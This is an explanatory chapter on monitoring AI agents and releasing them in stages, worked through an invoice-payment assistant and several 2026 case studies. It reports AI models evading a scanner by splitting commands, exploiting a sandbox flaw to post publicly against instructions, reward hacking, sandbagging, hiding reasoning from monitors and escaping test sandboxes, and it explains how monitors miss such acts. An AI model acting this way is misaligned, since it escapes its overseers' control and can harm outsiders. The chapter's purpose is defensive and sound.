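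The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can reveal a purpose that the action does not. When the assistant renews the document-signing subscription, for example, the tool call looks like an ordinary payment to an approved vendor, but the assistant may have written in its reasoning that nobody asked for a renewal. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that read only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

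The agent's own text could mislead a monitor, just as it could mislead auto mode's reviewer. A company can reduce this risk by running two monitors, one that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigating any case that either flags.

The invoice company may not have the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI vendors document, found that OpenAI gives outside developers summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the original text. Anthropic offers several display settings, and its Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. The company's monitor must therefore rely mainly on tool calls, results and network records. The model's developer can read the reasoning but does not know which suppliers the company trusts. Since September 2026, OpenAI has monitored for misaligned behaviour in all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves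 tools. This monitoring could catch an assistant working around a refusal, but probably not a payment to the wrong supplier.

Activations could reveal some of what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, or getting a good score by cheating on a task. The company built probes that detect this signal with little enough computation to run in real time. Such probes require access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model have to rely on the developer to run them.

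### Steps that each look acceptable

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which this model was trying to solve a problem and found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation system, but a scanner blocked the attempt. The model then tried to get the same result through a series of smaller steps that the scanner did not recognise. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

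A check that examines one command at a time has little evidence to use in such a case. Someone reading the session from the start would notice the refusal, the model's comments and the new attempt at the same goal. A *trajectory-level* monitor does this automatically, assessing what outcome the actions so far are leading to rather than whether the latest action is allowed.

OpenAI had paused access to the model after incidents like this one, and it added such a monitor before restoring limited access. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that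 machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI did not publish the counts, and a replayed session does not always take the same course as the original.

Unlike a rule-based tracker such as AgentTrust, a language model that reads the trajectory can detect dangerous sequences of actions that nobody has listed, but it occasionally misses a dangerous sequence or flags a safe one.

Judging whole sessions instead of single actions can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the invoice assistant's 100,000 daily actions belong to 2,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and the ten bad actions fall in ten different tasks. One task in 200 would contain a bad action, compared with one action in 10,000. A monitor with the same error rates as the earlier gate, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, would raise about 8 true alerts and 8 false ones a day. About half of its alerts would be correct, compared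 with 2% of the gate's blocks.

That gain is not automatic, because a long session contains more material that might look suspicious. If the monitor judged each of the 50 steps separately and raised an alert whenever any one of them looked bad, it would flag

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{50} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless sessions, or about 360 a day, assuming independent errors. The monitor does better only if it uses later steps to interpret earlier ones. A payment to a new account looks alarming until the monitor reaches the clerk's note about a phone call to the supplier.

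### What half an hour of delay allows

The company can run a monitor after each session, at intervals during the session, or continuously. The monitor's mildest response is to write a log entry, and the next is to alert a person. A monitor with more authority can pause the session, keeping its state so that the work can continue, or stop it and block the agent's credentials. Pausing and stopping matter most while the agent is still working.

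If an agent acts every 10 seconds and a person looks at an alert after 30 minutes, the agent has taken another 180 actions by then. The delay can be longer when monitoring starts only at the end of a session. If something goes wrong one hour into a four-hour session, the agent has time for 1,260 more actions during the remaining three hours and the half-hour of review.

After-the-fact review therefore limits repetition but cannot prevent the first harm. A simple formula separates the two. Let *L* be the loss from one bad action, *r* the number of times per hour the agent repeats it, *D* the delay before someone acts on an alert, *m* the monitor's miss rate, and *T* the time until someone discovers the problem without the monitor. The expected loss is

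$$L\,\bigl(1 + r\,[(1-m)D + mT]\bigr)$$

In a hypothetical case, an attacker has changed one supplier's bank details, and the assistant sends €4,200 to the false account every four working hours. Without a monitor, the company would notice at its weekly reconciliation 40 working hours later, after losing €46,200. A monitor that misses 20% of such cases and leads to action within half an hour reduces the expected loss to about €13,000. Removing the delay would save only another €420, while halving the miss rate would save about €4,100.

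When damage happens fast, reducing the monitor's delay matters more than reducing its miss rate. If the assistant deletes a file every 10 seconds and somebody would notice within an hour anyway, removing the half-hour delay prevents two-thirds of the expected further deletions, while halving the miss rate prevents only 8%. An organisation that worries about this kind of failure needs a monitor that works during the session. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI added real-time monitoring to its own tests after agents acted against real people during one of them.

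Neither improvement removes the 1 in the formula, which stands for the first bad action. Preventing that action requires intervening before it takes effect, and delaying the effect can be enough to allow this. If payments wait in a queue until the evening, a monitor that needs half an hour can still stop the first bad transfer, provided it can hold the queue.

### From a score to a person

A monitor usually begins by scoring each session automatically. A language model receives the trajectory and a description of what to look for, and returns a category, a level of severity and the steps that led to its judgement. The severity then determines what happens next. The invoice company might use a scale like this one:

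| Severity | Example | What the software does | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The assistant opens supplier records it does not need | Adds a log entry | A clerk reads a weekly sample |
| Moderate | It drafts a contract renewal nobody requested | Sends an alert | A clerk, the same day |
| High | It queues a payment to an account number taken from an email | Pauses the session and holds the payment | The finance manager, within minutes |
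| Critical | After a refusal, it searches for other bank credentials | Stops all sessions and blocks their credentials | Security staff, day or night |

Severity scores should reflect what could have happened in a session. If an agent issues a command that would have destroyed a database, but the command fails because of a typing error, there is no damage, but the agent may type it correctly next time. A company that scores sessions only by their results will give low scores to near misses like this one, which are its most useful warnings.

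The person who receives an alert performs *triage*, quickly judging whether the alert is correct and how urgent it is. They also need to work out the cause, because the response depends on it. After a planted instruction, someone needs to search other mailboxes for the same text, while an overeager renewal may only require a clearer task description. If the case exceeds the clerk's authority, the clerk passes it to someone who can switch the assistant off. A paused session should stay paused if nobody answers, for the same reason that an unanswered approval request should not lead to a payment.

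### OpenAI's monitor in March and October 2026

The best-documented example of such a pipeline is the one OpenAI uses for its own coding agents. In March 2026 the company disclosed that it had been reviewing internal sessions for five months with a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor examined the agents' tool use and reasoning after a session ended. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

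Over those five months the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 drew moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). The moderate alerts averaged six or seven a day, or at most about one in 20,000 sessions, which a small team can handle. Many of them came from staff deliberately testing the system.

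A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of what it should. At one alert per 20,000 sessions, the invoice company would receive an alert every ten days, even though its assistant takes ten bad actions a day. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that the monitor had flagged every case that OpenAI employees raised on their own. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches most bad actions, because those cases were obvious enough for an employee to notice.

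According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is of limited help. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as 0.1%, or 20,000 cases in 20 million sessions.

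By October, OpenAI had expanded the single reviewer into a series of layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI says the aim is for people to intervene before an incident escalates, whereas the March system reviewed sessions that had already ended. Monitoring has also grown beyond coding sessions to cover every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

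OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can be used to measure how many known cases the system misses, but they resemble past failures more than future ones. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already working on changes. A monitor can also perform well on the sessions it checks without covering every session that matters.

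### About half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also use a monitor to compare a new model with the one it will replace. For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A drop in flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. Both are plausible here, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which could make its misbehaviour harder to detect. But missed misbehaviour could explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's bad actions at about half the rate it caught Sol's. Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate tests of whether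 models respect security boundaries and stay within their authority. A real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the drop, though its size is uncertain.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this kind of simulation as one of several measures, alongside monitoring real internal use. The invoice company could run a similar test by replaying last month's invoices with the new model, with payments disconnected, and comparing the alerts. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged sessions from both models, which might reveal a change in the monitor's catch rate.

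### Reasoning that reveals less

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models could seldom control what appeared in their chain of thought, even when asked to. A bad plan was therefore likely to appear where a monitor could detect it. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra could control its reasoning better than Sol could. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

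A model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought if it can solve problems without writing out the steps or can control what the written steps contain. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced both abilities through the development of OpenAI's models. Unwritten reasoning improved as models became better at predicting text in their initial training, and some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

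This conclusion is uncomfortable for developers because the causes are also the usual ways to improve a model. A developer could in principle give up some capability to keep the reasoning readable, but would be less competitive as a result.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from tests on models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. The May forecast, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), drew on interviews with 25 experts.

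According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this unprompted.

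In another AISI test, models had to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the result makes it less likely that monitors can rely on actions alone when reasoning becomes uninformative.

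The trend also warrants caution because control over reasoning is only a proxy for what overseers care about, which is whether a monitor catches bad behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of monitoring test. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.59 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so some of this variation may be noise.

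*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues against relying on a model to reveal what it is doing when a task is so hard that it must write down its reasoning to succeed. Some researchers had hoped this would keep hard tasks safe to monitor. Monitoring is most difficult when the answer looks harmless and only the reason behind it is troubling. For example, an assistant might recommend a respectable supplier because of a line planted in that supplier's brochure, and an action monitor would find nothing wrong with the recommendation. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, also reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

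Incriminating reasoning remains strong evidence that a session is bad, but clean-looking reasoning is less reassuring when fewer bad sessions show visible signs in the chain of thought. Suppose 80% of bad sessions contain such a sign and harmless sessions almost never do. A session without one then has one-fifth of the original odds of being bad. If the share falls to 40%, a clean chain of thought lowers the odds only to three-fifths of the original. A monitor that closes cases because the reasoning looks innocent will become less accurate as models change in this way, even if nobody alters the monitor.

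Developers can make this worse by training a model to satisfy its monitor. If training penalises every bad plan the monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or not writing it down. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that models under strong pressure of this kind kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI's October account therefore includes a section on monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide.

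Choosing a monitor also involves a trade-off. A powerful recent model is better at interpreting what an agent is doing, but it may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same developer. An older model is less likely to share a newly acquired fault but more likely to lose track of a complicated session. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a weak monitor and collusion between monitor and model among the ways the last step can fail after every earlier step has worked. Running two monitors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

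### Alerts that people dismiss

A correct alert is useless if the person who receives it dismisses it, and security staff already have too many to read. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts in companies' security centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. At those rates, a team that had 100 such alerts in February would have had 785 in June, about 46 of them genuine risks. Model developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases.

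Under such a load, people look for quick reasons to close a case. An agent's reasoning often supplies one, because an overeager action comes with a sensible-sounding explanation. Another is that nothing bad happened this time. The losses along the pipeline multiply. If the monitor reads 99.9% of sessions, flags 80% of the bad ones and the reviewer accepts 70% of the correct alerts, then the company acts on

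$$0.999 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \approx 56\%$$

of bad sessions. Raising coverage to 100% would change almost nothing. If the reviewer instead accepted 90% of the correct alerts, the company would act on 72%.

The company can directly measure how well reviewers judge alerts by inserting recorded cases with known answers into the queue, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, and by having a second person recheck some of the alerts that the first one closed. Reviewers should have to record why they closed an alert, and they should see the original steps beside the monitor's summary, which may be wrong. Grouping related alerts also helps, because reviewing twelve alerts about one fraudulent supplier takes far less time when they are handled as a single case.

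The number of alerts also depends partly on spending on computing, since a more thorough automatic check can remove false alarms before a person spends time on them. OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring outside use of Astra as significant. Frequent reading makes monitoring expensive. A monitor that reads a 50-step session once, at the end, reads 50 steps. If it starts again from the beginning after every step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps, about 25 times as many. Reading after every tenth step takes only three times as much as reading once, and leaves at most nine completed steps unread at any time during the session. Reusing the computation from earlier readings reduces these differences, and a first layer that uses little computing can limit full readings to sessions that look unusual.

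The most thorough monitor is also the most intrusive. The invoice assistant's trajectories contain employees' messages, suppliers' bank details and perhaps a colleague's misdirected sick note. In OpenAI's March system, as Tarre reports, human reviewers received only the sessions the monitor had flagged. This protects most employees' privacy, but it conflicts with the need to sample unflagged sessions for problems the monitor missed. The company can ease the conflict by masking names and account numbers in the sample and recording who opens each transcript. It also has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. Deleting them after a week would limit what a thief could steal, but if a fraud were discovered at the end of the month, investigators might not have the session in which it began.

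## Releasing in stages

Until the assistant works on real invoices, the company can only estimate how often its gate and monitor will fail. *Staged release* limits the harm if those estimates are wrong. The company gives the system more users, tools or freedom in steps, and takes each step only if the results of the last one justify it.

A system usually moves from simulation to limited internal use, then to vetted outsiders, and then to general release. In simulation, the invoice assistant would process last quarter's invoices with payments disconnected. The finance department would then use it on live invoices. After that, ten long-standing suppliers could write to it directly before it was opened to all suppliers.

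### Four settings that move separately

A stage combines four settings. *Access* determines who may use or contact the system, and *tools* determine what it can change. *Freedom* is how much it may do before it needs an outside decision. *Safeguards* are the filters, gates and monitors around it. The company can change each setting independently. For example, it can let every supplier write to the assistant while clerks still release every payment.

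Changing one setting at a time makes failures easier to explain. If the company admits 200 new suppliers and lets the assistant pay without approval in the same week, it will be hard to tell which change led to a wrong payment. The two changes are also riskier together. Mail from strangers does little harm while a clerk approves each payment, and letting the assistant pay without approval is fairly safe while only trusted suppliers can write in. With both changes in place, an instruction planted in a stranger's message could trigger a payment that nobody has checked.

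The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that adopt agents, treats any increase in scope, tools, autonomy or authority as a controlled change that needs new evidence and new approval. It also treats evidence as specific to the configuration tested, so if an agent makes 500 payments without error and its model is then replaced, those payments are only weak evidence of how the new model will perform.

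Safeguards can start strict and loosen later. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to obstruct more legitimate work than it wants in the long run.

### What to write down before each stage

The company should set its conditions before a stage begins, because by the end of the stage people have deadlines and a project to defend, and almost any single failure has an explanation that makes it look like an exception. For the invoice assistant, the written plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

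| Stage | Evidence needed to expand | Events that force a pause | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with last quarter's 390 payments | Right payee and amount on all of them; every fake invoice refused | Any contact with a live system | Rebuild the test copy |
| Internal use; clerks release each payment | 300 payments in a row that clerks release unchanged | An attempt to get around a refusal | Clerks process invoices by hand |
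| Ten vetted suppliers; payments up to €500 without a clerk | 1,000 payments with none to a wrong account; monitor catches planted test cases | One payment to a wrong account | Withdraw the payment credential; clerks release payments again |
| All suppliers | Monthly samples stay clean | The same events, or a jump in alerts | Restore the previous model, instructions and permissions together |

The World Economic Forum's guide calls for two named people, one who answers for the deployment and one who accepts the risk, and both must sign before the agent goes live. The organisation should also decide in advance who settles disagreements between them. Before launch, engineers must confirm by testing in the real environment that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and restore the earlier process.

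*Rollback* means returning to an earlier model, permission or system state after a problem. Restoring only the model is often not enough. If a company brings back last month's model but keeps this month's broader permission to make payments, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

A developer that returns to an earlier version of a model also has to remove the cause of the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking. It resumed training from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the behaviour again.

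### How much a clean record proves

If each use fails with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, then all *n* of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure that happens once in 1,000 uses has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 uses. The chance is 63% in 1,000 uses and 95% in 3,000.

The same formula works in reverse. Suppose a stage ends with no failures in *n* uses. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

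$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A hundred clean uses are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean uses. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. A stage meant to show a rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 uses if all are clean and about 475 if one fails.

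A small company that makes 30 payments a week would need almost two years to reach 3,000, which would rule out only error rates above one in 1,000. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take 19 years.

The bound also shows how fast a release can safely grow. After *n* clean uses, the next *N* uses could bring as many as

$$\frac{3N}{n}$$

failures on average without contradicting the record. If each stage is ten times as large as the last, this is 30. Thirty badly worded reminders would be tolerable, but thirty payments to strangers would not, and in that case the company should expand more slowly or keep the clerk.

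The bound assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the invoices are independent, so it is too optimistic when either assumption is false. If the monitor and the clerks together catch only a share *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), which is 3.75/*n* at a catch rate of 80%. A hundred invoices from the same five suppliers, all on the same templates, are not independent and test the assistant on little more than five kinds of invoice.

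### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages as the company describes them:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
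| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the system handles only mild to moderate acne with treatments applied to the skin, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

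The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company also limits the permission to twelve months and to what the company's written proposal describes. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm or present the agreement as the state's endorsement. An end date is a useful default because the pilot stops unless someone decides to extend it.

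If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. This figure reflects the safety of the AI and the doctors together, because two doctors approve every prescription in the first stage. The agreement rate is a better measure of the AI alone, though 95 agreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The agreement rate also treats a mild difference of opinion about creams the same as a missed allergy.

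The second stage is the first real test of unsupervised prescribing. Five hundred patients without a serious event would lower the bound on the rate of such events to 0.6%. If the app went on to treat 10,000 people, 60 serious events would still be consistent with that record. Nobody expects that many, because acne treatment is well understood and low in risk, which is why the company chose it. Most of the evidence for safety comes from the drugs' long history, and the pilot mainly tests whether the AI gives them to the right patients.

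Sampling in the third stage finds common problems much better than rare ones. Suppose the system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The monthly sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one dangerous prescription. Over nine months the chance rises to about 83%, but by then the system has written about 18 dangerous prescriptions. The rule that a doctor looks at every reported side effect should catch some of these sooner, provided patients report their side effects.

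An earlier Utah pilot is larger, but its task is harder. Since January, a system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly, there would be barely more than one per drug, so the first stage can provide almost no evidence about any particular drug.

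Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That would fall short of the 95% that Nolla needs. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review. The reviewer should gain nothing from expansion, because a company that evaluates its own results has an interest in reaching the next stage.

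### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it passed the company's existing tests before staff began using it. Their use of it is the best public example of a release stage working as intended, although some of the harm could not be undone.

One failure happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The AI model working on the contest found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submitting results on the public site GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and used it to post the result on GitHub.

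Earlier models had given up on that step when they met the barrier, which helps explain why the tests missed the problem. There is little reason to test an hour of attempts when models stop after a few. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leak was harmless, but if the model had posted a customer's data or a working cyberattack, closing the submission would have done just as little to contain it.

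OpenAI paused access after this and the incident in which the model got past a scanner by splitting a credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them at the last moment. It turned the failures into new tests, added the trajectory-level monitor, and gave staff a better view of what the model had done in a session. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained the model to retain them.

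In the replay tests described earlier, the new safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour. In one case, without good reason, the model connected to other machines in its user's account and tried to reach colleagues' machines. After the tests, OpenAI restored only limited internal access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, the company reported that it had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards.

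Replay tests are good evidence about known failures but weaker evidence about new ones. The weeks of use without incident after access was restored provide some evidence about new failures, but OpenAI didn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI also reports that models that did better on the incident-based tests behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that the lessons carried over to new situations.

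### More ability for vetted partners

A developer can release a model that finds and exploits software flaws to different groups under different controls, rather than in a single sequence of stages. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters, to selected partners. A classifier screens each request from the public. Anthropic assesses each partner organisation once, then leaves much of the day-to-day control to that organisation.

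Vetting a partner can establish its honesty more easily than the security of its systems. In the Claude evaluation incidents described earlier, the configuration mistake was in a third party's environment, and nobody involved meant any harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
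- Before the real runs, the model itself tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It must stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for another way through.
- The prompt states limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that there is no internet access can turn out to be false, and the model may then doubt that the systems it finds are real.
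- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of scope.

These are conditions for entering a stage, and they came after organisations had been testing for some time. When Anthropic published the list, Mythos 5 partners already had the model, but Anthropic was still developing the corresponding practices for them.

OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which the general version includes. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then extend them through Daybreak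 Blue, its access programme for defensive work.

Part of the evidence came from a simulated cyber evaluation with very hard tasks, where testers deliberately left openings for the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The difference is far too large to be luck in any reasonable number of tests. But even a hundred tests without an attempt would be consistent with Astra trying this in up to 3% of tasks, and it runs far more than a hundred tasks.

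Giving defenders the stronger version early lets them repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. But it also makes each partner's account worth stealing, and a thief would get the model without the public version's filters. A programme for vetted partners therefore needs the narrow credentials and monitoring described earlier at least as much as a public one does.

### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

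Waymo's driverless taxis operate in 15 American metropolitan areas. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes an expansion process that starts with closed-course trials and moves to phased testing on public roads. Freeways came later, and Waymo had opened freeway rides to passengers in only five of its markets.

In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides because its cars kept entering construction zones. A federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo had updated the software to handle road closures better and was preparing to resume freeway rides.

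The problem recurred about three months later. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

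Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. The department saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed, and the record supports the department's view. Three cars in one closure are not independent accidents, because every car runs much the same software and a gap in it appears wherever the same situation arises. For the same reason, it made sense for Waymo to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply.

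Waymo continued its street service and returned only its freeway service to an earlier stage, where it kept testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. It could do this only because it can separately control which roads its cars may use and whether a human driver is present.

To reopen the freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not said how much proof it wants or set a date. The evidence should be counted in closures encountered rather than miles, because a car can drive a long way between closures. Waymo's favourable crash statistics don't measure this reliability either, because they cover all its driving. If "reliably" meant entering at most one in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 in a row without entering one, and any closure where the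 specialist at the wheel had to step in would have to count as a failure.

Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo issued a further recall in November after its robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that the filing contains no final fix. Waymo's first return to the freeways shows why the written plan needs a condition for resuming service as well as one for suspending it. An update is a reason to resume testing, but only the test results can justify carrying passengers.

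### What a small release cannot reveal

Early users differ from later ones. The ten vetted suppliers send tidy PDFs and have dealt with the company for years. Later suppliers will send photographs of crumpled paper, invoices in other currencies and bills for work nobody remembers ordering. If 2% of later invoices are of a kind that never appeared in the early stages, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, they alone add one percentage point to the overall error rate, even if the assistant made no mistakes early on. The company can reduce this problem by including difficult suppliers in the trial and counting results separately for each type of invoice.

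Someone who has found a way to redirect payments gains little by using it while the assistant can pay only €500, and would do better to wait until the limit rises. The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker chooses when to act. A period without attacks is therefore poor evidence that the system resists them. At each stage, the company learns more by paying people to attack the assistant when it is configured with the next stage's permissions. A model might also behave better while it is being tested, and the World Economic Forum lists deliberate underperformance during evaluation among the signs that should lead to immediate containment.

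Rare disasters seldom appear in small samples, even when the users are honest. After 3,000 clean payments, the error rate could still be one in 1,000. If the worst error could cost €10 million, the expected loss could be as high as €10,000 per payment, far more than the company would save in clerks' time. A hard limit of €10,000 on each loss reduces that figure to €10. The company cannot run the assistant long enough to observe how often the worst outcomes happen, so it has to rely on limits it can verify in advance.

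Internal use is already a form of deployment, because the model can affect people outside the company. The clerks' stage involves real payments to suppliers, and the speedrun model published its result when only OpenAI's staff had access to the model. Evaluations can also harm outsiders. Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into another organisation's systems, and the company then paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI now counts unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during development as well as after release. Developers therefore need the controls they would want for customers to be in place when their own staff start using the model.

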